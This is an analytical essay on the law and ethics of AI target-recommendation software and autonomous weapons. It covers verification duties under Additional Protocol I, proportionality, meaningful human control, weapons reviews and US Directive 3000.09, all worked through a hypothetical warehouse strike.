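The United States interprets some of these rules in its own way. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) notes that a US Navy handbook also counts objects that sustain a war effort, such as oil exports, as military objectives. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

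### Whether the building is a lawful target

Suppose software rates a warehouse on the edge of a town 92% likely to be a military store. The newest image of it is two years old, and the officer who must approve or reject the strike has an hour to check.

Under Article 52, a warehouse is a military objective only if it passes two tests. Its nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank passes the first test by its nature. An ordinary warehouse usually passes only because of its use, so it becomes a civilian object again if the enemy army moves out for good.

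The score therefore covers only part of what the officer has to decide. It doesn't cover the second test, which a store of winter tents far behind the front might fail. It is also based on a photograph taken two years ago. Suppose 92% was right at the time, and one in 20 such stores returns to civilian use each year. The figure is now about 83% (0.92 × 0.95²), ignoring any buildings that changed from civilian to military use. In a town that armies have fought over, one in four might return to civilian use each year, which would lower the figure to 52%.

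The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt rules out an attack. Article 52(3) gives houses, schools and places of worship as examples of normally civilian objects, and a warehouse that used to hold grain would probably count too. Schmitt argues that doubt triggers the presumption of civilian use only if it is serious enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the danger to the attacker's own forces, the target's military value and the chance of a later opportunity to attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) instead frames the question as whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack in that situation.

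By either standard, 92% might be enough to attack a building from which rockets are being fired, but too little for one that could still be attacked tomorrow. Schmitt's list is awkward, however, if it lets a target's value help determine how much doubt is acceptable. An officer may then need less evidence that a building is military the higher the software rates its importance.

### What the officer can feasibly check

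Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, humanitarian and military. Some states clarified this when they joined the treaty. Algeria's declaration, which WIPO reproduces, refers to the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Schmitt gives the example of a surveillance drone that could improve identification of a target. Sending it may not be feasible if the enemy is likely to shoot it down, or if it would save more civilians elsewhere.

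No score is high enough to satisfy this duty by itself, and even 99% would not excuse an officer who skipped a useful five-minute check. In an hour, the officer with the warehouse could request a drone flight or a recent satellite image, search the no-strike list, look for notes from other agencies and ask an analyst what produced the 92%. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* says that users must cross-check such outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence, and must not make them the sole basis for a legal assessment. If the officer does not request an available drone, they have probably breached the duty to verify, even if the warehouse turns out to be full of shells.

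If no new image arrives within the hour, what the officer should do depends on the reason for the deadline. If the enemy is about to load rockets from the warehouse onto trucks, the officer has to decide with the information available. But if the deadline comes from the headquarters' own schedule, waiting until tomorrow may be a feasible precaution.

The ICRC argues similarly that an army that chooses an autonomous weapon too fast for anyone to stop cannot use that speed to excuse the lack of a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. By the same reasoning, a headquarters that approves 1,000 targets in a day cannot simply say that its reviewers had no time. A commander could answer that hitting many sites at once has real military value, but that has to be true of the particular target, and it is less likely to be true of a warehouse, which cannot move during a longer review.

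Besides verification, Article 57 requires the officer to choose the weapon and timing that minimise civilian harm, and to give an effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. If bombing an empty road junction would stop the same supplies, the officer should choose the junction. If a drone shows families sheltering in the warehouse after the officer has approved the strike, the military must do everything feasible to call it off.

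### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available at the time. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed Soviet troops were about to pursue his army, although they never did. In the Galić case in 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected.

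The standard protects people who make honest and reasonable mistakes. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unforeseeably causes 15. The attack is still proportionate if five deaths were not excessive. By the same logic, a lucky result does not make a reckless decision lawful.

Software changes what information is reasonably available. In 1999 an officer could not have searched a million old intelligence notes for the address of one building. An officer whose platform can do this in seconds would find it harder to explain why nobody did, so better tools may make the law more demanding. A reasonable commander would also want evidence for the 92% figure, such as test results for similar buildings in similar towns.

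The standard could also weaken if most officers in an army approve every target the software scores above 90%, because a defence lawyer can present that habit as evidence of what reasonable officers do. Judges should reply that common practice is only evidence, and that an entire headquarters can be careless. But judges who have never used the software may find it hard to say so with confidence.

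### Why proportionality is hard to turn into a number

Suppose a drone arrives in time and films soldiers carrying shells into the warehouse. The warehouse is now clearly a military objective, but a family lives next door. Article 51 prohibits the attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the law has no accepted definition of "excessive", and that nobody can apply the rule by counting dead civilians against dead fighters. They compare two attacks on the same command post, each expected to kill five civilians. An attack early in a war may bring a large advantage, but one made when the enemy is already in disarray brings much less.

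Lawyers also disagree about how much to count as military advantage and how much to count as harm. Several states, including Britain, France and the United States, measure the advantage from an attack as a whole. The warehouse could then be worth more as one of twelve stores supplying an offensive than it would be alone. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, but says the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, since otherwise an attacker could credit any strike with the value of winning the war. When assessing harm, the ICRC includes indirect effects that the attacker can reasonably foresee. If the blast is likely to cut the water supply to a clinic, the resulting deaths count even if they happen weeks later and miles away.

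Militaries already calculate part of this. A collateral-damage estimate uses the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and how likely people are to be inside to predict civilian casualties. For the warehouse, it might predict nine deaths from a large bomb at noon, six from the same bomb at another hour and one from a smaller bomb at that other hour. If the smaller bomb would also destroy the store, the officer can choose it over the large one without deciding how many destroyed shells would justify a civilian death.

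The estimate cannot show whether that one death would be excessive. According to Schmitt, militaries use it to decide how senior the approving commander must be, and that commander then judges proportionality. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that armies must fully carry out the duties of constant care and precaution before and during this judgement. The estimate helps most with these duties, because comparing two ways of attacking one target is much easier than comparing deaths with military advantage.

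An estimate of civilian harm can also be wrong because the target was misidentified. If a warehouse assumed to be a military store is now a clothing workshop with 40 employees, the estimate may include the family next door but omit everyone inside.

Schmitt and Thurnher think that programs could in theory do some of the weighing. A person would set the maximum acceptable civilian harm for each type of target, and raise or lower it as the war changed. They suggest that a limit of one civilian per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. The person would then be making the judgement earlier, before anyone knows which tank it will be or what it will be doing. Officers using decision-support software could also come to treat a preset limit as an allowance. An officer who sees an estimate of two deaths and a limit of three may stop looking for a way to cause none, although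 Article 57 still requires the officer to look.

### Whether the law requires a human decision

Lawyers on all sides of this dispute agree that people remain responsible for attacks, but they disagree about whether a person must judge each attack or may rely on judgements that people built into a machine beforehand. They developed most of their arguments with autonomous weapons in mind, and those arguments apply differently when software only makes recommendations.

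The ICRC argues that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may do technical tasks for them. Article 57 of the treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and states and armed groups can act only through human beings. In 2019 the states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed that human judgement is essential to using such weapons lawfully, and the ICRC applies the same principle to decision support. In its view, someone who attacks solely because of a program's output is a "human rubber stamp" and has not assessed the attack's lawfulness. The ICRC therefore recommends that interfaces show how current the data is and let users challenge an output, and that armies slow down at some points to leave time for deliberation.

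The wording of Article 57 is good evidence of who has the duty, but much weaker evidence of how much thinking that person must do personally. Commanders have always relied on other people's conclusions. A government could accept the whole article and still argue that its officer *decided* by choosing to trust a well-tested program.

*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) offers a theory that would rule out this answer, which Lieblich (2016) summarised for a UN meeting of experts in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. Modern wars mostly pit powerful states against armed groups, so an attacking state exercises something like government power over the civilians in its path. Officials with such power must consider each case and may not bind themselves in advance. Lieblich reads the duty of "constant care" in Article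 57 as a similar obligation to exercise discretion until the last moment before an attack. An autonomous weapon follows choices that programmers made earlier, so nobody exercises discretion when it selects a target.

Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule against binding discretion. The rule respects the person whose life is at stake by requiring the decision-maker to consider that person's own case, and it leads to better decisions over time, because nobody can write rules for every situation in a war. One objection is that a bullet also follows a course fixed in advance. Lieblich replies that circumstances rarely change in the moment before it lands.

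An officer who approves every building scored above 90% has given up the discretion this theory requires just as thoroughly as one who lets the software decide, even though the software only recommends and the officer can still say no. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen* (1971), in which Britain's highest court held that a minister could follow a general policy but had to remain willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. By that standard, an officer could use 90% as a rule of thumb, but would have to look at the two-year-old image and consider what might have changed.

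The theory's legal basis is weak. Lieblich acknowledges that the law of war does not directly refer to principles of administrative law, and a state could reasonably deny that two words in Article 57 incorporate them. The comparison with government also fits a drone campaign in Somalia better than the war in Ukraine, where two large armies face each other.

Schmitt argues that the law does not forbid machine decisions as such. The law distinguishes between weapons that nobody can use lawfully and lawful weapons that can be used unlawfully, and Schmitt puts autonomous weapons in the second group. Even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful against tanks in an empty desert. The attack must comply with the rules, but neither people nor machines have to be perfect. Wood (2025) similarly argues that the principle of distinction regulates how armies use weapons rather than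 the weapons themselves, and so cannot support a blanket ban.

Even on this view, Schmitt writes, an army may not use an autonomous weapon in isolation if other feasible means would measurably improve the identification of its target. In the warehouse case, the officer must therefore use the hour. The ICRC would require the same, as would Lieblich and Benvenisti. The three positions probably lead to the same result for most decisions that officers now make with Maven or Delta.

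These views would lead to different conclusions if the software became more accurate than its reviewers. Suppose careful tests showed that the program misidentified two buildings in 100, while officers who studied all the evidence and sometimes overruled it misidentified about four. On Schmitt's reasoning, relying on the program could be lawful, and the duty to minimise civilian harm might even favour it. The ICRC would still require a person to assess each attack, and Lieblich and Benvenisti would object to the loss of discretion even though human review would produce about two more errors per 100 buildings.

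The treaty does not clearly settle that case. Its wording supports the ICRC's position on who must make the legal determination, but its standard of reasonableness gives Schmitt a good argument that this person may rely heavily on a proven tool. Since no military has published a record like the one in the example, a government that used Schmitt's argument today would still have to show that its software was accurate enough.

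### Whether weapons reviews cover the software

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The rule long predates software that proposes targets, and it is unclear how much of that software it covers.

Schmitt defines *means* as weapons and weapon systems, and a weapon system as a weapon plus the items associated with its use. *Methods* are the tactics and procedures armies use to fight. A program that passes coordinates to one type of missile could count as part of a weapon system, but a platform like Maven, which serves many different weapons, fits better under methods. The difference matters for the United States because customary law clearly requires only the review of weapons.

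The ICRC takes the broader view that states must review decision-support software if it is part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use a weapon. It recommends similar reviews for all such software that informs decisions to use force or detain people, at least as a matter of policy. On this view, a program that nominates buildings for attack clearly needs a review, but it is less certain that one that only translates intercepted calls does.

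States can also go further than the law requires. The US Air Force rules that Schmitt describes cover weapons, cyber capabilities and planned modifications to either. The Pentagon could treat targeting software the same way without conceding that Article 36 applies to it. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the campaign group Article 36, which is named after the provision, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until they agree on new rules.

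Even a mandatory review might miss the main dangers. Schmitt says that reviewers generally consider a weapon's intended use in the abstract and leave proportionality and precautions to the people who carry out each attack. A program that suggests buildings as targets would probably pass such a review easily because an army can use it lawfully, but the danger in the warehouse example comes from an old image and a busy officer. The ICRC therefore wants reviewers to consider how people behave when they use the software, including automation bias. Reviewers could test this by planting errors, such as outdated images in target files.

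The review would also have to be repeated as the software changed. The ICRC calls for a new review whenever a modification alters a system's function or effects. The 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven in 90-day cycles, so a similar programme could need four reviews a year, or more if developers retrained a model between cycles. Without these reviews, the 92% on the officer's screen might come from a version that no lawyer has examined.

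## The moral case for human judgement and the case against it

The law is unclear about what an army should do if careful tests show that its software picks targets more accurately than the officers who review its choices. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) separates two questions that are easy to confuse here. Researchers could test whether a machine can make life-and-death decisions to an acceptable standard, but no test could settle whether a machine ought to make them at all.

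Some moral objections to machine decisions would disappear if the machine never misidentified anyone and never broke the law of war, while others would remain. Like the legal arguments, most of these objections are about autonomous weapons and apply less directly where a person still approves each strike.

### The case for letting machines decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known defender of autonomous weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, exhaustion or anger over a friend's death, none of which affects a machine. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), which argues for banning some of these weapons, quotes the writer Paul Scharre's summary of Arkin's view that such weapons "could be programmed to never break the laws of war". Arkin would translate the law and the commander's orders into computer code, and an "ethical governor" would block any action they forbid.

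A machine can also take risks that nobody would ask of a soldier. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. It may contain a bomb or a frightened family, and a soldier who waits to find out may die. If a robot waits instead, the army risks losing only the robot.

Some critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this argument. Christof Heyns, then the UN expert on unlawful killings, called for a pause in developing them, but he also told the UN Human Rights Council (2013) that robots would typically not act out of revenge or panic, and that they do not rape. He added that they could record everything they did, and might disarm or immobilise an enemy whom a soldier would have shot.

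There is also evidence that people make many of the mistakes that better recognition might prevent. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) reject the case for autonomous weapons, but they cite research by Larry Lewis which found that close to half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from human misidentification. Better software would not prevent all of these casualties. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a ditch, and a perfect image might look the same in both cases.

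If a machine would kill fewer civilians, an army that refuses to use it accepts extra deaths for the sake of a principle. The people who would die as a result would probably care more about surviving than about who made the decision. In the earlier hypothetical example, a program misidentified two buildings in 100, and officers who sometimes overruled it misidentified four. If all those mistakes led to strikes, a campaign against 13,000 targets, as in Iran, would include 260 wrong strikes with the program in charge and 520 with the officers in charge.

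Asaro replies that an army with such a program should use it to advise people. Remote control can also remove much of soldiers' fear by moving them out of danger, without automating the decision. This is a good answer if the reviewers improve on the program's choices, but in the example they made them worse. An army could address this by letting reviewers veto the program's strikes but not add their own. A veto cannot cause a strike on the wrong building, but it can spare a real military target, which also leads to deaths if the target is a gun shelling a town.

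Arkin's argument is also weaker when applied to decision support than to soldiers at a checkpoint. An officer who approves strikes from a distant headquarters is seldom in immediate danger and has usually not just seen a friend killed. The officer may still be tired, rushed or working from a false assumption, but an army can reduce those problems with more staff and longer reviews.

### Objections that better machines could answer

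#### Context and common sense

Heyns wrote that decisions in war often require common sense, an understanding of people's intentions and a sense of where events are heading. He argued that people at least might have these qualities, while robots do not.

Asaro gives the example of deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, and so has lost protection from attack. For an act to count under ICRC guidance, it must be likely to cause military harm or to harm protected people or objects, the harm must follow directly, and the act must be meant to support one side against another. A farmer who phones a cousin about a passing convoy and one who phones the enemy's gunners may use almost the same words. To tell them apart, an analyst may need to know who received the call, what the farmer expected to happen and whether anyone forced the farmer to call. Asaro contrasts this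 kind of decision with chess, whose rules need no interpretation.

The argument that machines cannot understand context was stronger in 2012 than it is now. Davidovic describes how an agent built on a language model might compare drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks. It could treat the mismatch as a clue instead of averaging the numbers. Her example is hypothetical, but it involves a kind of interpretation that critics once thought only people could do. Language models still make strange mistakes, and in the CSIS tests they often changed their answers when researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order. These failures are a good reason to distrust current models, but not to conclude that no machine could ever understand context.

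Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, because people need judgement to apply the rules and to recognise exceptions. Their argument does not depend on the current state of technology. It is a serious problem for Arkin's governor, which would follow rules that people had written. It is less of a problem for a model that learns from examples, which might reach the same verdicts as a thoughtful person without anyone having written the rules down. Researchers can test whether a model does this.

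#### Responsibility

Robert Sparrow argues against autonomous weapons on the grounds that a just war needs someone to answer for the deaths in it. His argument works only if nobody can fairly answer for a death that a machine chose. Renic and Schwarz report that the philosopher Deane Baker and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller think somebody can, because people make the decision when they program and deploy the weapon, and the machine only carries it out. Renic and Schwarz reply that developers train these systems instead of simply programming them, and improve them by correcting their errors, which in war may mean deaths. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that engineers should build military robots that respond properly to blame. This might make the robots behave better, but it would probably mean little to a family that wanted somebody to answer for a death.

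The responsibility argument would be much weaker if the machine never made mistakes. There would be no wrongful deaths to answer for, and a commander could take responsibility for the lawful ones, because the machine would have done what the commander intended. Purves and colleagues point out that there might also be a "merit gap", with nobody to praise when a machine behaves well, although they find this much less worrying. As software improves, cases of unfair blame should become rarer, but they could also become harder to resolve, because the remaining errors would be the ones nobody had foreseen.

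### A lawful target that soldiers spared

In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre describes a mission from his time as a US Army Ranger in Afghanistan. His team was hiding on a mountain near the Pakistani border when a girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats. They later realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to Taliban fighters, who soon arrived. When the team discussed afterwards what they should do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting the girl.

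Scharre believes the law would have allowed soldiers to kill the girl. Her reports helped the fighters to attack, were part of a coordinated operation and supported one side, so she appears to meet all three of the ICRC's conditions, none of which mentions age. A lawyer could object that soldiers should not kill a child they could easily catch, and the ICRC's guidance says that the amount of force must still comply with the rest of the law. But a machine that attacked every lawful target within range might well have killed her.

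Arkin's supporters could answer that programmers should add a rule against attacking small children. That rule would have protected this girl, but it would not settle what to do about a 13-year-old boy with a radio, or a six-year-old carrying a grenade towards a crowded truck. A model trained on many such cases might judge them as well as Scharre's team did, and other soldiers might judge them worse, so the story does not prove that only people can show mercy. But it shows that "never break the laws of war" is too low a standard, because a machine could meet it and still do something every soldier in the team found unthinkable.

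The case is just as troubling for decision support. Suppose a program located the girl's radio and put a dot on the map labelled "enemy spotter, 93%". The label would be correct, so it would count as a success in a test of the program's accuracy. An officer many miles away could approve a strike without learning that the spotter was a child. To show mercy, the officer would need to see her, or at least be told her approximate age.

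### Objections that would apply to a machine that never erred

#### Dignity and the human decision to kill

Heyns also argued that machines should not have power over human life and death because they "lack morality and mortality", in remarks quoted by JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Asaro argues that nobody may take a life unless a person has made an informed and considered decision about that life. He compares this to a trial, in which the defendant can question whether a rule fits the case and appeal to human understanding. In his view, no level of performance would justify replacing either the judge or the person who decides to kill with a program.

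The most obvious objection is that war already denies most of its victims any such consideration. Heyns complained in a later article, quoted by Renic and Schwarz, that the target of a machine has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". A soldier hit by a shell fired from 20 kilometres away has no such avenue either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it is morally worse for a machine to kill a soldier than for a person to. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that several philosophers have criticised the use of dignity in this debate.

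Renic and Schwarz answer that dignity concerns how the attacker reached the decision, not what the weapon does to a body. The officer who ordered the shelling could at least have thought about the people under it, whereas a machine cannot recognise what a human life is worth. This difference is real, but it is small if the officer saw only a map reference.

The point about survival is harder to answer. If villagers could choose in advance between an army whose officers wrongly hit four buildings in 100 and one whose machine wrongly hits two, most would probably choose the machine, and it would be strange to overrule them for the sake of their own dignity. Survivors of a wrong strike might still want someone who could explain why it hit their house. Dignity therefore seems a good reason to insist on a human decision when doing so causes few or no extra deaths, but a weak one when it causes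 many.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, say that people either accept the principle behind the dignity argument or do not. Asaro replies that the principle is already implicit in the law of war and the right to a fair hearing. But those rules developed when only people could make such judgements, so they are weaker evidence about what we should do when machines can make them too.

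#### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' second objection is about motives. They imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a country whose people mostly belong to that group invades, he joins the army and kills only enemy soldiers, obeying the law fully. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does, because he kills for a terrible reason. They also consider a sociopath who follows every rule but is unmoved by moral reasons. They argue that a machine resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons, even if it always selects the right target.

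One reply is that a weapon does not need reasons of its own. A cruise missile has none, and we judge the people who launch it. Purves and colleagues would answer that an autonomous weapon differs from a missile because it chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd result that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would raise a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine would choose its victims. They add that the improved mine might still be better overall, since it would spare the children. It is also unclear at what point a machine begins to choose. Sparrow's later essay *Robots and Respect* discusses autonomy as a spectrum, with landmines at one end and human beings at the other.

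Purves and colleagues say that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for example if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. The objection would still apply, because even a perfect machine would lack moral reasons. But by their own account, it would not be enough to defeat Arkin's argument if he is right about the number of lives saved.

### Restraint and systematic killing

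Arkin's argument is mostly about crimes driven by emotion. Renic and Schwarz reply that some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised, and that taking emotion out of war does nothing to prevent such killing.

They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's resistance to mass violence. The first is authorisation, in which a superior's approval makes people feel the decision is no longer theirs. The second is routinisation, which breaks the killing into small tasks, so people concentrate on doing each one well and rarely have to ask what it is for. The third is dehumanisation, in which people come to see the victims only as members of a category.

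One of their examples is the Vietnam war, in which US commanders measured progress by counting dead enemies. This gave soldiers a reason to kill suspects and to classify almost anyone as an enemy. Another of their examples is the US drone programme, which began by targeting senior terrorists and gradually relaxed its standards. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

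Renic and Schwarz claim that AI strengthens the three processes. A program can seem neutral and more competent than its users, so the users defer to it. It presents killing as a queue of similar tasks, and it turns each person into a set of data points that either matches the enemy category or does not. Renic and Schwarz also discuss the Nazi camps, but they say explicitly that they do not equate autonomous weapons with the camps or with genocide.

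But people were making the decisions in Vietnam and in the drone programme. Human involvement does not guarantee restraint, and a supporter of Arkin could cite both cases as evidence for handing the decision to a machine. Renic and Schwarz reply that people often fail to show restraint but machines lack the capacity for it. A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners may refuse. Heyns noted that robots would not deliberately make civilians suffer "unless specifically programmed to do so", and nothing would make a robot with that programming refuse.

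There is little direct evidence that AI has weakened restraint in practice. The comparison of strikes in Somalia, for instance, cannot separate the effect of Maven from the effect of looser rules. Renic and Schwarz have shown that it is reasonable to fear this weakening, but not how often it happens.

Their argument may become stronger as AI improves. Doubt about a target's identity is one of the most common reasons to hold fire, and a machine that was never wrong would remove that doubt. An army might then kill thousands of conscripts, all of them lawful targets, whom it could have captured or bypassed. Heyns similarly worried that governments might go to war more readily if machines took most of the risks.

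Soldiers might also get worse at moral decisions if they seldom had to make any. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) calls this "moral deskilling". The US Patriot officers' skill at tracking aircraft declined in a similar way.

### What meaningful human control requires

Many critics of autonomous weapons want people to keep "meaningful human control", but governments and engineers have lacked a detailed account of what the phrase means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account on a theory of when people are responsible for their actions. Under that theory, a person is responsible only if the process that led to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. The first condition fails if, for example, someone sees a good reason to go outside and help a neighbour but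 a severe phobia prevents them. The second fails if the person has been brainwashed. The paper adapts both conditions to people who act through machines.

#### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons. This includes how the system would behave if the facts were different. If an army wants to avoid killing children, its system must report children if and only if they are at the target, and the attack must change accordingly.

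A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Most of the wolf pictures contained snow, so the program did well, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The target database entry for the school in Minab also failed the tracking test, because it stayed the same when the building's use changed. An entry that nobody will update fails the test even while it is still true, because it would not change if the building's use did.

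#### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

This person need not be present at the moment of attack. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when the crash happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a commander could in principle control an autonomous weapon through decisions made before its launch. Asaro disagrees and wants a human decision for each use of force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that having a person in the loop does not guarantee control, because that person might only press a button whenever a light comes on.

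A responsibility gap can arise even when everyone means well. The programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate what the system can do. Nobody then understands both the system's limits and who is responsible for its use. This could happen just as easily with decision-support software as with an autonomous weapon.

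The two conditions do not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an illegal attack may have full control of it, and is guilty for that reason. The account also leaves open whose reasons a system should track and how reliably it should do so, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether Maven meets them. Better AI should make tracking easier, but it could make tracing harder if fewer people understand what the system can do. If only one engineer understood it, that would be weak grounds for saying that an army is in control.

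### What the arguments mean for the person who approves

Some of these objections do not apply directly to decision support, because the person who approves a strike has moral reasons, can show mercy and can answer for the decision. But that person may get no chance to use these abilities. Heyns wrote that supervisors are in practice out of the loop if they cannot access the information behind a robot's decision, and the same is true of an officer who sees only a label and a score. In an interview with Tank, Elke Schwarz applies the argument about restraint to Lavender and Gospel, which in her view marginalise human agency and put speed and scale first.

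Davidovic lists four purposes that people want human judgement to serve: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. The purpose affects where people should exercise that judgement. If the aim is only safety, it makes sense to put people wherever they catch the most errors, and to remove them from steps where tests show that they add more errors than they catch. If the aim is dignity, someone has to consider the people whom a particular strike may kill, even if this never improves accuracy. If the aim is responsibility, someone has to know enough about the strike, and have enough power to stop it, to deserve the blame for it.

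Asaro says that the approver needs enough time to deliberate, suitable training, good information and accountability for the result. Without these, he writes, the person may be "no better than an automaton". He also argues that it is irresponsible to design a system that forces people to decide in such conditions. The duty therefore falls on the commanders and developers who set up the work as well as on the approver.

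Officers could use the argument about right reasons as a practical test. Before approving a strike, an officer would write one or two sentences on why this target should be attacked and who else might die, without mentioning the program's score. For example, the officer might write, "The warehouse holds shells for the guns firing on the town, and the family next door left this morning." Writing "The system rated it 92%" would fail the test, because it explains only why the officer believed the label. An officer who cannot write anything better has not yet made the decision that Asaro has in mind.

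To preserve restraint, officers must also be free to refuse a lawful strike. Commanders could record the reasons for refusals and avoid ranking staff by the number of targets they approve, since that could create the same kind of incentive as the body count in Vietnam. They could also make sure the screen shows facts that don't affect whether a target is lawful but might change a decent person's mind, such as a spotter's age.

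The need for human judgement depends on the target. Dignity and mercy matter most when software nominates a person by name, or a building where people live. They matter little when the target is an incoming missile or an unmanned radar in an empty desert, and a fast automated response may protect people.

This would not necessarily make a large campaign impossible. Even with 1,000 targets in a day, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example had enough time to write two honest sentences about most of them. They would probably not have enough time at the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

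## National policies and company limits on military AI

US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, requires human judgement over the use of force but sets no minimum time for it. The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012. The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

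### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive does not define the phrase. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement changes with the environment. This vagueness is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing incoming missiles has far less time to decide than staff planning next week's strikes.

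But the phrase does not specify whether a person must judge each target, what that person must know, or who decides whether the level of judgement was too low. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it kept the wording, which CNAS (2023) calls a centrepiece of the US position at the UN.

Other clauses are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request operator input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls readily, and relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain its data sources. An officer who sees only a label and a score could reasonably object under that last clause if it applied to the software that produced them.

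NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text does not require a human in the loop. Lawfare says many people, inside and outside the Pentagon, also wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, so it does not cover the CIA.

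### Which weapons need senior review

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the department's research chief at the first review and its acquisition chief at the second.

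| System | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes |
| The same drone with an added mode in which an operator picks each target | Yes |
| Drone that can attack only what an operator has selected | No |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat against drones | No |
| Automatic jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | No |

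The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, so either no weapon had qualified or every weapon that did had received a waiver. Four years later the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any specific weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

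Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Tan imagines a drone swarm launched at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones are allowed to search for the tanks individually, a weapon that needed no senior review will determine which vehicles belonged to the group.

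### Why software that recommends targets escapes

The directive applies only to weapon systems. One could plausibly argue that a platform that stores target files, ranks them and passes coordinates to many different guns falls outside it.

If the Pentagon instead treated the platform as part of a weapon, the platform would have to meet the rules on testing and controls, but it would still need no senior review. The directive lists identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and prioritising selected ones as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. On paper, even an officer who accepts forty suggested buildings an hour counts as having selected them.

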